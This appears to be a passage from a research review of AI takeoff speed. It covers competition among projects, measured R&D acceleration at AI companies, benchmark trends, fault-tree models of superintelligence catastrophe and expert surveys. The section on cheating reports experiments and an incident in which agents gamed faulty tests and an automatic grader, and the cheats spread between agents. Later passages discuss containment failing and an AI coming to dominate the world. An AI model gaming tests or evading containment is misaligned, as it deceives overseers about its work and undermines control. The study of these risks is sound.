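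| Fixed costs | A large share of the total, which keeps competitors out | A small share |
| Trade in improvements | AI systems can't easily use each other's knowledge or code | They can |
| Gains from more hardware | Large: leaders reinvest their profits in chips | Small |
| Imitation | No easier than discovery | Easier than discovery |
| Secrecy | Projects keep innovations for their own use | Projects sell or publish them |
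| Slower projects | Leaders absorb or eliminate them | Leaders leave them alone |

Training costs today are so high that few companies can compete, but companies have been quick to imitate one another. These factors interact. For instance, high fixed costs might leave only three projects, but if they could easily copy one another, all three could stay level through a very fast takeoff.

Speed affects the outcome mainly through imitation and secrecy. In a fast takeoff, a project may gain more by using an innovation to improve its own AI than by selling the innovation. The same lead in time also becomes a bigger lead in capability. If capability doubles every year, a project three months ahead is 19% more capable than its rival. If it doubles every month, the same lead makes the project eight times as capable. The risk-modelling project therefore expects faster takeoffs to be more concentrated,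 but is highly uncertain by how much, because progress could also speed up equally for all projects, so that none could pull ahead.

### Whether a spread-out takeoff must be slower

Suppose ten projects each own a tenth of the world's AI chips. If they shared every result and divided the work, they could progress as fast as one project that owned all the chips. If they shared nothing, each would have a tenth of the agents, and its research effort would be (1/10)^λ of the pooled effort, or 32% at a λ of 0.5 and 16% at 0.8. If progress were proportional to effort, a takeoff that lasted one year with pooled research would last about three years at a λ of 0.5 and six at 0.8.

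Splitting the workforce among projects slows progress less when λ is low, because a large project would have wasted much of its extra workforce on duplicated work anyway. Real projects also fall between the two extremes, since some methods leak within months while others stay secret, and each leak brings the pace of ten projects closer to that of one large project.

Rivalry can also increase the total effort. Competing companies may raise more money and buy more chips than a single project would, and they have less reason to stop for safety checks. A single project with no apparent rivals could take years over each step. The slowest takeoff might therefore be one run by such a project, if it chose to go slowly.

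Takeoff can be fast even when it is spread across many agents, as in Hanson's forecast of an economy that doubles every few weeks or months. Measured by output, spreading AI widely could even make takeoff faster, because a thousand firms would put new capabilities to work sooner than one secretive laboratory would. Having many rivals makes it less likely that one of them takes control of the rest, but it is little guide to how much time people will have to react.

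### Cheating that spreads

Agents that build on each other's work can also pass on bad habits. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments that gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to suit the tests. An agent could submit correct code and fail, stop and report the faulty test, or cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test required. The experiments covered six frontier models and 20,111 agents, counting an agent again for each round it worked, though most used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

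The results below come from different experiments with that model, so the comparison is rough.

| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only its own task | 7% |
| Teammates' honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled as accepted | 94% |
| The same, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

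The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But the rejected cheats stayed in the shared record, and 59 of the 172 agents who came next saw one and then cheated too. Vaid suggests that the "accepted" label works as permission. Agents could also learn from the record how to pass a test that every honest solution had failed, which may explain why they copied even rejected cheats.

In teams with an empty record, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, even though no outsider had started the cheating. Vaid traced this to one sentence telling agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Among single agents who read that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had an empty record and didn't read it.

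Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one persistent cheater in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Vaid also planted honest agents. When these stayed silent, the share of all agents that cheated on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds, but it was only 12% by then when they posted warnings about the faulty test.

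A run with about a hundred research agents went wrong in a similar way. According to the technology site tbreak, the agents had solved 37 problems honestly when one of them found a way to fool the automatic grader. The trick spread through their shared library, and within 27 minutes the group had used it to pass the remaining 34. About 24% of the agents objected by auditing the fakes, warning others or filing complaints, but had no tools to stop the exploit. Anyone counting solved problems would have thought the group had nearly doubled its output in half an hour.

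Large groups of agents could corrupt their own research and so slow takeoff. If 30% of results are fake, and a new result relies on three earlier ones chosen at random, the chance that all three are genuine is only 34%. The developer would have to check everything that enters the shared record. If checking a result took half as long as producing it, a third of the agents would be checking at any time. Agents duplicate less work when they read more of each other's results, but this can also let cheating spread further. In Vaid's networks, cheating reached 34% of agents when links were random and 26% when they stayed within clusters, which suggests such an effect, although the experiment had little power to detect the difference.

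There are good reasons to expect a smaller effect. Developers can choose models that are less prone to cheating. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the experiments, never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Developers can also keep some tests hidden and label work as accepted only after it passes them, as Vaid recommends. Early warnings help too. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when there was no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

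It is also unclear how long the habit lasts. Vaid gave some agents a second problem in the same conversation, with nothing in the record. Of those whose first record had also been empty, 32% cheated, compared with 70% of those whose first record had contained an accepted cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. The experiments used only programming tasks with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them.

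Real incidents are harder to interpret. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes agents that picked up exploits from a message board, but notes that they probably found the board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat. The board may have served more as a justification for cheating than as the source of the idea.

Even a serious cheating problem might slow research less than ordinary duplication does. If 30 of 100 agents wasted all their time on cheats that everyone else ignored, effective research effort at a λ of 0.5 would fall from 10 to 8.4, while duplication alone reduces it from 100 to 10. The large losses come when other agents build on the faked results. Hidden tests can prevent most of that in programming and mathematics, but they are much less useful for judging whether a research direction is promising or a model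 is safe. Large groups of agents are therefore likely to speed up the parts of AI research that have reliable tests well before they speed up the rest.

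## What measurements inside AI companies show

A company can easily count how many agents it runs at once and how much code they write. It is harder to find out whether its models are improving faster as a result. Two detailed attempts appeared in November 2026: METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* and a report by OpenAI on its own researchers and their agents.

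### What would count as evidence

Takeoff has not begun by Bostrom's definition, because no AI yet does nearly all cognitive work as well as people. Davidson counts takeoff from the point when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, and nobody measures that share. Companies can still look for the feedback loop that would drive a takeoff. The clearest sign would be a pace multiplier (the current rate of AI progress divided by an earlier baseline rate) that is due to AI's own contribution and keeps rising.

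A multiplier that settles at 2 is a weaker sign, since progress is then faster but no longer accelerating. One year of data can't establish even a lasting doubling. If an index normally rises by 10 points a year and one unusually good model adds another 10, the year looks like a doubling whether or not the trend has changed. Scores from later models are needed to tell whether the index is now rising faster or only made a one-time jump.

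Measures taken at different points between a researcher's keyboard and a better model can also disagree widely, as the 2026 figures for Anthropic show.

| Measure | Multiple of the earlier level | Why it may differ from the pace of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Code each person adds per day | 8 | Code is only part of research, and more of it may be padding |
| Staff's guesses of their own speed | 12 | Faster people still wait for experiments and training runs |
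| Growth of a benchmark index | 1.9 | The index covers only tasks with checkable answers |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 | Much of the evidence for it is secret |

### Code, experiments and self-reports

Anthropic says that the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) argues that the gain is still more than twofold, although some of his colleagues at METR disagree. In a simple economic model, a researcher who spends a share *a* of the day on coding, and writes eight times as much code in that time, becomes 8^*a* times as productive. That is 2 times if coding takes a third of the day and about 2.8 times if it takes half.

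Kwa assumes that a line of code written by an agent does as much as one written by a person. If agents use twice as many lines for the same job, the real increase in code is fourfold, and the two results fall to 1.6 and 2.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that staff said, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. The answers came from informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji, and METR gave them little weight. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey, saying that the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and people are poorly calibrated on such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer in that survey as a "no".

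It isn't clear what people mean by such answers. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold gain from Mythos, an earlier Anthropic model, strictly. The company would have to value having the AI as much as having no AI but staff who did everything four times faster, including meetings and thinking. The essay considers a gain that large very unlikely. Someone who votes "12" in a poll may be thinking only of the tasks they give to the AI.

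The number of experiments is a slightly closer measure of research output. OpenAI reported that experiments per active experimenter in August 2026 were the highest since its records began in January 2025. But the company's computing power had also grown significantly, so some of the increase may have come from additional chips rather than agents.

A controlled trial could separate these causes, but trials are becoming harder to run. METR found that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers by 20% in early 2025, and began a larger experiment that August. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they no longer trust the data from the larger experiment. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who benefit most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, which biases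 the estimated benefit downwards. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. It is also hard to measure how long a task took when a developer had several agents working on different tasks at once.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The team saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try those models.

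Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. A multiplier of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

The public part of the evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) gives METR's main estimate of the acceleration in the index as 1.9-fold, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of them fitted the data about equally well.

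Much of that range comes from assumptions about the relative difficulty of the benchmark tasks. A model earns a higher score by solving harder tasks, so its score depends on how much harder those tasks are assumed to be. If scores rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 points in the year after, the multiplier is 1.9. But if the hardest tasks are closer together in difficulty than the index's scoring implies, the 19 points might really be 11, which would reduce the multiplier to 1.1.

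The estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR includes models from every developer. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, which would exaggerate the later rise. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case the Anthropic-only figure may be the better guide to Anthropic's progress. Which explanation is right matters a lot, because the lower multiplier means a 40% acceleration and the higher one means 90%.

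Unreleased models made a lasting change in the pace of progress look more likely than a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone fit a single jump in progress, with Mythos, and the old pace otherwise. The newer internal models don't fit that pattern, and adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

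METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but was much less sure what did. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, and that other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff did not agree on the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the main cause. AI had not yet independently carried out any major model-training task with a large impact, so most of its effect came from people working with it.

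*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This may be the most important finding in the assessment for takeoff, but outsiders can't check it because, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said these details were confidential and could help its competitors go faster. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and indicate where they depended on the removed evidence. It added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers who saw everything might still disagree with METR.

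There are still some reasons to trust the result. METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a multiplier of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Anthropic's own figures were close to METR's. In August it had said publicly that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of 2, while its private report gave a central estimate just below 2. Brinsa reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. But both organisations relied on data from the same company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than an independent measurement would be.

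### How much faster the researchers must be

A doubled pace of progress is compatible with researchers who work many times faster, because their labour is only one of the inputs. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons backwards from the pace to the labour:

1. Capability grows through better software and more training compute. If each supplies half of the growth and compute keeps to its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double.
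2. Better software takes experiments as well as researchers. If the two matter equally and the compute for experiments doesn't speed up, tripling the pace of software takes nine times as much labour.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the boost to labour has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace.

Allowing for some uncertainty in the first step, Cotra estimates a boost of 4 to 9 times at the start, and perhaps 10 times by now. She compares the tenfold boost to every researcher living through ten days for each day outside. This is more than a company would gain by giving everyone nine colleagues, since large teams waste effort. She also notes that it is close to the staff's own answer of 12.

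That agreement is weak evidence, because the calculation is very sensitive to the starting figure. The table applies Cotra's first two steps to the values that would not surprise METR and counts only the 80% of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI.

| Pace multiplier | Part due to AI | Pace of software progress | Labour needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.24 | 1.5 times | 2.2 times |
| 2 | 1.8 | 2.6 times | 6.8 times |
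| 3 | 2.6 | 4.2 times | 18 times |

Almost any answer the staff might have given would have fallen somewhere in the last column.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". The company reaches it when capabilities advance twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic has already crossed it. However, Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for part of METR's baseline period, so doubling the baseline rate may not meet the threshold.

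### Whether benchmarks can show acceleration

In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* tested for acceleration across the whole field. It used four measures: Epoch AI's own capabilities index, the length of tasks that models complete half the time in METR's tests, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight curves, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date. It fitted the curves to the data up to a certain point, checked how well each predicted the following six months, then added one more AI model to the data and repeated the test.

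Three of the four measures had accelerated. A pair of straight lines fit the data best overall, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several curves with continuing acceleration also fit individual measures well, so the test could not determine a growth rate.

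WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused on training models for these conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it may have missed an acceleration. The three measures that did show acceleration cover mostly mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, so developers can train models by trial and error. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

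Epoch AI's result makes METR's harder to interpret. METR's baseline runs from March 2024 to October 2025, and reasoning models arrived during that period, so the baseline probably mixes a slower trend with a faster one. If progress became 2.5 times as fast a third of the way through the baseline and never changed again, METR's comparison would still give a multiplier of 1.25. Part of the measured acceleration may therefore have begun during the baseline, and may come from the arrival of reasoning models rather than from AI doing research.

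Another objection to every such trend is that benchmarks may only rank models, as Lewis (2026) argues in *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*. A higher score suggests that a model is better, but a small increase in score could reflect a large gain in capability or almost none. Measuring acceleration requires a scale on which equal steps mean equal progress. Without one, estimates can vary widely, as METR's do, from 1.1 to 2.9.

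Counting discoveries avoids part of this problem. In an August study listed in METR's *Notes*, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked for an acceleration in public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. Such records are closer to real research output than test scores are. But the total rises when people search harder, counts trivial and major findings equally unless someone weights them, and omits anything a company keeps secret. Companies have the most reason to hide better ways to train AI, which are the improvements that matter most for a feedback loop. METR has also separated human from AI contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Training time is a natural measure of progress there, though small models may be a poor guide to large ones.

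On 20 November METR followed its assessment with an update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In it, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the abilities most relevant to AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure. Evaluators want to know how long a task takes a person, which is slow and expensive to find out when the task takes weeks. Public models also reveal little about a company's latest work, since METR's case for a lasting acceleration at Anthropic relied partly on models the company had not released.

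### What OpenAI's agents finish

OpenAI's data come from real work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the share of research tasks that agents finished without human help, grouped by how long the tasks would take a person.

| Human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These are shares of the tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, so they don't mean that AI does 46% of OpenAI's research. Success also depended on the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

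Changes in what researchers delegate can raise or lower agents' average success rate. OpenAI reported in September that its staff were giving agents longer and higher-level tasks than before. In a hypothetical case, agents in March succeed at 30% of routine tasks and 10% of novel ones, and 80% of their tasks are routine, so their average is 26%. By October they succeed at 60% and 30%, but only 40% of their tasks are routine, so the average is 42%. With the March mix of tasks it would have been 54%. The effect reverses if researchers learn what agents do well and delegate only that. Agents that hadn't improved since March would then go from 26% to nearly 30%.

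Agents that fail more than half the time can still save work. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, checking an agent's attempt takes 15 minutes, and the researcher does the task by hand if the agent fails. Delegating to an agent that succeeds 46% of the time cuts the researcher's average time to 1.9 hours. At a 79% success rate the average is 0.9 hours, and at 25% it is 2.5, hardly better than working alone. If checking took an hour, delegating at 25% would take longer on average than doing the task by hand.

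OpenAI expects its researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate. Very little of what agents wrote in August was high-level planning still, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports the company's view that people remain central to AI development. But agents seem to have eased at least one bottleneck, the need for technical help from colleagues. OpenAI's researchers were asking for it less often, and one team had stopped holding support sessions so that it could work on other improvements.

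### Task lengths in tests and at work

Naam (2026) thinks data like OpenAI's discredit the best-known forecasts of a fast takeoff. Many of these forecasts rely on METR's chart of the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks with the lengths at which agents inside OpenAI and Google succeed 80% of the time. For 1 September, the benchmarks implied 26.7 hours for the best models. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's figure of about 9 minutes. The ratios fall to 33 and 41 when he uses benchmark estimates for the companies' own models. He also finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts had predicted.

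Naam is right that benchmark lengths greatly overstate what agents can do alone in ordinary work. Test designers choose tasks that a machine can grade, which leaves out many of the complications of a real job. METR found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written code that passed a popular programming benchmark. Errors in the measured human completion times are too small to explain the gap. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in those times could change the task lengths by a factor of 2.3, whereas Naam's smallest gap is a factor of 33. The trend's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

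His finding of slow growth is less secure, because it depends on the 80% standard. Fitting the usual S-shaped curve for success against task length to the four percentages OpenAI published gives these rough task lengths.

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October figure for 80% is close to Naam's 12 minutes. By the 80% standard, agents barely improved in seven months, but by the 50% standard, the length of task they could finish doubled about every five months. None of these figures is precise, because each month's curve has only two points and the 80% lengths are far outside the range of the data. Still, they show that the same results can support claims of both rapid progress and near stagnation.

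Factors other than task length can also prevent high success rates. If 15% of the tasks people delegate are impossible as described, because of a missing file or a contradictory instruction, an agent must complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Naam lists impossible tasks among the criticisms he has received, along with the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead of the two companies he studied. He had little Anthropic data, and he calls the company's secrecy irresponsible.

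Naam's evidence counts strongly against forecasts that assume agents can already work alone for days on ordinary research. It counts less against acceleration itself. METR's estimate concerns how fast Anthropic's models improve, whether people or agents do the work, and people who check and correct unreliable agents may still get much more done. But a loop that depends on people checking the work can't run faster than they can check it, so Naam's reliability gap would have to close before AI research could move faster than human pace.

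### What the data reveal about barriers

METR's estimate is some evidence against the strictest version of the compute bottleneck. If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute were 0.5, unlimited AI labour could at most double the pace of software progress while compute followed its previous trend. METR's central estimate implies a factor of 2.6 on Cotra's assumptions, which is above that ceiling, though Anthropic might have exceeded the limit by moving chips from other uses to experiments. An elasticity of 0.7, with a ceiling of about 5, would fit the data just as well as no ceiling.

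The returns to research, *r*, remain unknown. Estimating them from Anthropic's records would require knowing how much effective research effort had grown, and estimates of that growth from polls and code counts differ by a large factor. Repeated assessments would help, because if AI's contribution kept growing but the pace multiplier stayed at 2, the growing difficulty of research would be cancelling out the extra help.

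Training time would be much easier to measure. METR dated each Anthropic model from the day most employees could use it. If those dates were public, researchers could see how long each generation takes, which Ord's argument about runaway growth depends on, and whether that interval is shrinking.

In August, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments. The company's data show that computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week, but researchers moved chips to other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop. Restricting one model may therefore slow a company's research much less than it slows work on that model, provided the older models are still worth improving.

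Missing ideas are harder to detect. Scores on existing benchmarks could keep rising without warning until AI reached the limit of current methods. Reasoning models show that a new method can raise capability in one step and make later progress faster, as Grace found with jumps in other technologies. But they can't show how many such methods remain.

Neither company's figures cover physical tests or the building of chip factories.

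## Expert surveys and scenario models

Forecasters have to use judgement to estimate how missing ideas, control and competition will combine in a takeoff, because it hasn't happened yet and measurements at two companies can't show this. Some draw diagrams of which events could lead to which, and others ask many people how likely each event is.

### Diagrams of how takeoff could happen

Engineers who assess nuclear power stations use fault trees, diagrams that start from an accident and work backwards through the failures that could cause it. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, applied the method to superintelligence. In their tree, a catastrophe requires all of the following:

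1. AI can reach superintelligence by improving itself.
2. People build a "seed" AI that is able to start the process.
3. Containment fails, and the AI becomes able to dominate the world.
4. People fail to give the AI safe goals.
5. The AI doesn't make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters it from acting on its unsafe goals.

Takeoff comes in at the third step. Containment includes limits that keep an AI from improving itself to superintelligence, and barriers around a superintelligence that already exists. Barrett and Baum first write that containment fails if the limits "or" the barriers fail, but then explain that both must fail. They presumably mean both, because a superintelligence behind a working barrier is still contained. If each independently had a 50% chance of failing, containment would fail 75% of the time with "or" and 25% with "and".

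The limits on takeoff can fail in six ways. The AI may acquire much more hardware, develop faster hardware or write smarter software, and each of these can happen rapidly (a hard takeoff, which leaves people no opportunity to intervene) or gradually (a soft takeoff). If each of the six had a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be 47%. If all six depended on one event, such as the discovery of a design that can improve itself, that chance could be as low as 10%.

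Since the same three routes appear under both headings, the tree doesn't explain why a takeoff would be hard rather than soft. The only cause Barrett and Baum suggest, following earlier writers, is when the seed AI is built. A seed AI built early would probably take off slowly, because the available hardware and programming languages would be worse. Building it early would also leave less time to work out how to make it safe.

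The tree is more useful for showing which precautions depend on speed. Brain-computer interfaces might help people keep up with AI in a soft takeoff but not in a hard one. Trainers can use reward and punishment to shape an AI's goals as it improves, but only if takeoff is slow enough for them to take part. Proving in advance that an AI's goals will stay safe would work at any speed, but it would delay the launch, and a developer in a race may not accept the delay.

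Barrett and Baum assign no probabilities because they consider many of the quantities too uncertain. They were also unsure how the conditions combine in one part of the tree, so they labelled two junctions "AND/OR?". The tree therefore lists what someone would have to estimate before judging how likely a hard takeoff is, but it doesn't show whether one is likely.

The project Modeling Transformative AI Risk built a network of disputed questions instead of a tree of events. An answer to one question makes answers to others more or less likely, without necessarily causing them. For example, an early arrival date for human-level AI is evidence that few breakthroughs remain. The network has four outputs: whether there is an intelligence explosion, whether capability jumps near human level for other reasons, how fast the economy grows afterwards, and whether capability is spread across many systems.

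An intelligence explosion is the network's default. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* reasons that human-level AI could automate research into AI just as it could automate everything else, unless AI research is a special case. Any of three conditions would block an explosion through better software:

- Improvements get harder to find at an exponential rate or faster.
- Intelligence has a ceiling not far above the human level.
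- Progress has to wait for physical processes that more intelligence can't speed up.

If each of the three blocking conditions had an independent 30% chance of holding, the software route would have a 34% chance of being open. If the three always held or failed together, the chance would be 70%. The network also includes a hardware route, in which AI designs better hardware that can run more AI. The project acknowledges that the network leaves out the possibility that software and hardware could together sustain an explosion when neither could do so alone.

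After an explosion, the economy grows faster and faster until it nears physical limits; otherwise, it settles at a new steady growth rate. To estimate that rate, the project starts with the farming and industrial revolutions, which alone suggest that output would next double every few days or weeks. It then adjusts the estimate for how easy AI is to improve. Two past transitions provide little evidence for a forecast, and the project plans to give a range spanning several orders of magnitude.

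The network helps show where the four positions set out at the start disagree. Yudkowsky and Christiano both expect an explosion, so both must think at least one route to it is open. Yudkowsky also expects a jump near human level, which in the network probably leaves a single project ahead. The other three expect no jump, so many systems can stay close together. Hanson's forecast of doublings every few weeks or months is close to the historical starting point. The sceptic expects much slower growth, and so must either give history much less weight or think that AI is very hard to improve.

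*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* gives no probabilities for these outputs, and it treats intelligence, capability and economic usefulness as a single quantity. Its network can therefore give only one answer for all three, even though usefulness can jump while accuracy stays on trend, as with the 100-step jobs that one mistake ruins.

### Asking people for the weights

For *Examining the Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022) ran a survey on 14 "dimensions" of the future of AI, such as takeoff speed. Each dimension had three or four possible "conditions", such as fast. The paper's text counts 47 conditions, but its table of results lists 46. They received 79 completed surveys on how likely the conditions were and 42 on how each would affect society and security. Fewer people completed the questions about effects, apparently because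 many experts found them too speculative.

The ratings below are averages on a scale from 0 to 100. A high impact means a serious threat to stability.

| Question | Condition | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeoff speed | Slow: decades or longer | 33 | 20 |
| | Moderate and uncontrolled: months to years | 55 | 60 |
| | Moderate and competitive: months to years | 55 | 50 |
| | Fast: minutes, hours or days | 45 | 88 |
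| Technical barriers | Current methods are enough | 50 | 76 |
| | Current methods need an addition | 72 | 42 |
| | AI needs an entirely new approach | 60 | 34 |
| Safety methods | Current ones carry over to advanced AI | 42 | 34 |
| | Advanced AI needs new ones | 69 | 55 |
| | Every system needs its own | 53 | 76 |
| Form of advanced AI | An "ecology" of interacting systems | 66 | 32 |
| | A single general AI at human level | 51 | 74 |

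Survey respondents gave fast takeoff the highest impact rating of all the conditions. They thought it less likely than a moderate takeoff but more likely than a slow one. They also doubted that today's safety methods would work on future systems. The possibility that every system needs its own safety method, which could set a minimum time for each generation of AI, scored a little over 50.

These ratings are not probabilities. Respondents rated each condition separately, so the four ratings for takeoff speed add up to 188. Rescaling them to total 100 would put fast takeoff at 24%, but no respondent gave that figure.

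The online form for the likelihood survey, *Instructions*, raises further doubts. Respondents were told to assume that AI can reach radically transformative abilities this century and can improve itself recursively, so anyone who thought self-improvement would stall had no good way to say so. The form also gave two different probability scales, with "very unlikely" meaning 5–20% in the introduction and 0–10% just above the questions. Fast takeoff was defined as taking "hours/days", but the label beside the answer boxes was "hours/weeks".

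An average of 45 could mean that most people were unsure or that they were sharply divided. If 44% of respondents ticked "very likely" and everyone else ticked "very unlikely", the average would be about 45. Kilian and colleagues found that people with only basic knowledge of the field gave scattered and often extreme ratings, while more experienced respondents stayed closer to the average. The published ratings combine both groups.

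Kilian and colleagues drew their sample partly from people who already cared about the subject. They approached companies with AI safety teams, machine learning researchers, and risk analysts in defence and intelligence, but also recruited through alignment forums and conferences on existential risk. An open call, *Scenario Mapping Advanced AI Risk*, invited readers of an effective altruism forum to fill in the survey. Respondents rated their own expertise.

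One of the survey's main conclusions, its confidence in "multiagent environments", may result from a change of label. It rests on the rating of 66 for an AI ecology, which the paper defines as a digital ecosystem of AI systems that interact, adapt and evolve. The online form called this option "high narrow" and described it as AI that equals or surpasses people at most tasks, with each system confined to its own domain. *Definitions for Conditions*, a list of definitions linked to the survey, also uses the label "high narrow" but mentions "a mix of agents and services". It is probably an earlier draft of the paper's appendix, because it covers the same dimensions in nearly the same words but has some different dates and no entry for fast takeoff. If respondents saw the form's wording, their ratings show that they thought specialised AI was likely, but are little evidence that they expected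 groups of agents to drive a takeoff.

### From ratings to scenarios

Kilian and colleagues built scenarios by combining the conditions in pairs and averaging their likelihood ratings. General AI at human level was rated 51 and a competitive takeoff 55, so the pair gets 53. But two events can't be more likely to happen together than the less likely one is to happen alone. If the ratings were probabilities and the events were independent, the chance of both would be 28%. The error grows with the number of conditions. Fourteen conditions rated 60 each still average 60, but the chance of fourteen independent events all happening, at 60% each, is 0.08%.

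Removing repeated and inconsistent pairs left 1,120. A clustering algorithm sorted these into four groups with similar scores, and a scenario was written for each group.

| Scenario | Takeoff | Trigger | Advanced AI arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing Act | Slow, with AI widely available | A new paradigm, found by individuals or a small group | After about 2062 |
| Accelerating Change | Moderate, with several leading companies | Embodiment: AI that learns through a real or simulated body | 2042 to 2062 |
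| Shadow Intelligent Networks | Unexpected, across a network of agents | An insight into how intelligence works | 2042 to 2062 |
| Emergence | Fast, inside one company or state programme | Spare computing power that current methods suddenly exploit | Before 2042 |

The parts of each scenario were grouped together mainly because they had similar ratings, though the scenarios read like accounts of cause and effect. Emergence, for example, takes place outside the West. Respondents thought advanced AI was less likely to originate in Asia and the Pacific than in the United States and Europe, but more dangerous if it did. Fast takeoff also combined a middling likelihood with a high impact, so the two ended up in the same scenario, even though the survey did not include a question about whether takeoff would be faster in Asia.

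Kilian and colleagues also looked for conditions whose ratings tended to rise and fall together, and found two large groups. One contained fast takeoff, an arms race, weak governance, spare computing power, current AI methods and a single leading project. The other included cooperation, strong governance, a new paradigm and arrival after more than 40 years. Every condition in the first group that appears in the table of results had an impact rating of at least 53, and every one in the second had at most 56. The division is therefore almost entirely between what respondents found dangerous and what they found safe, so the first group can't be treated as a list of what makes takeoff fast. Byrnes, who expects a new paradigm to produce the fastest takeoff, would dispute grouping it with the safe conditions.

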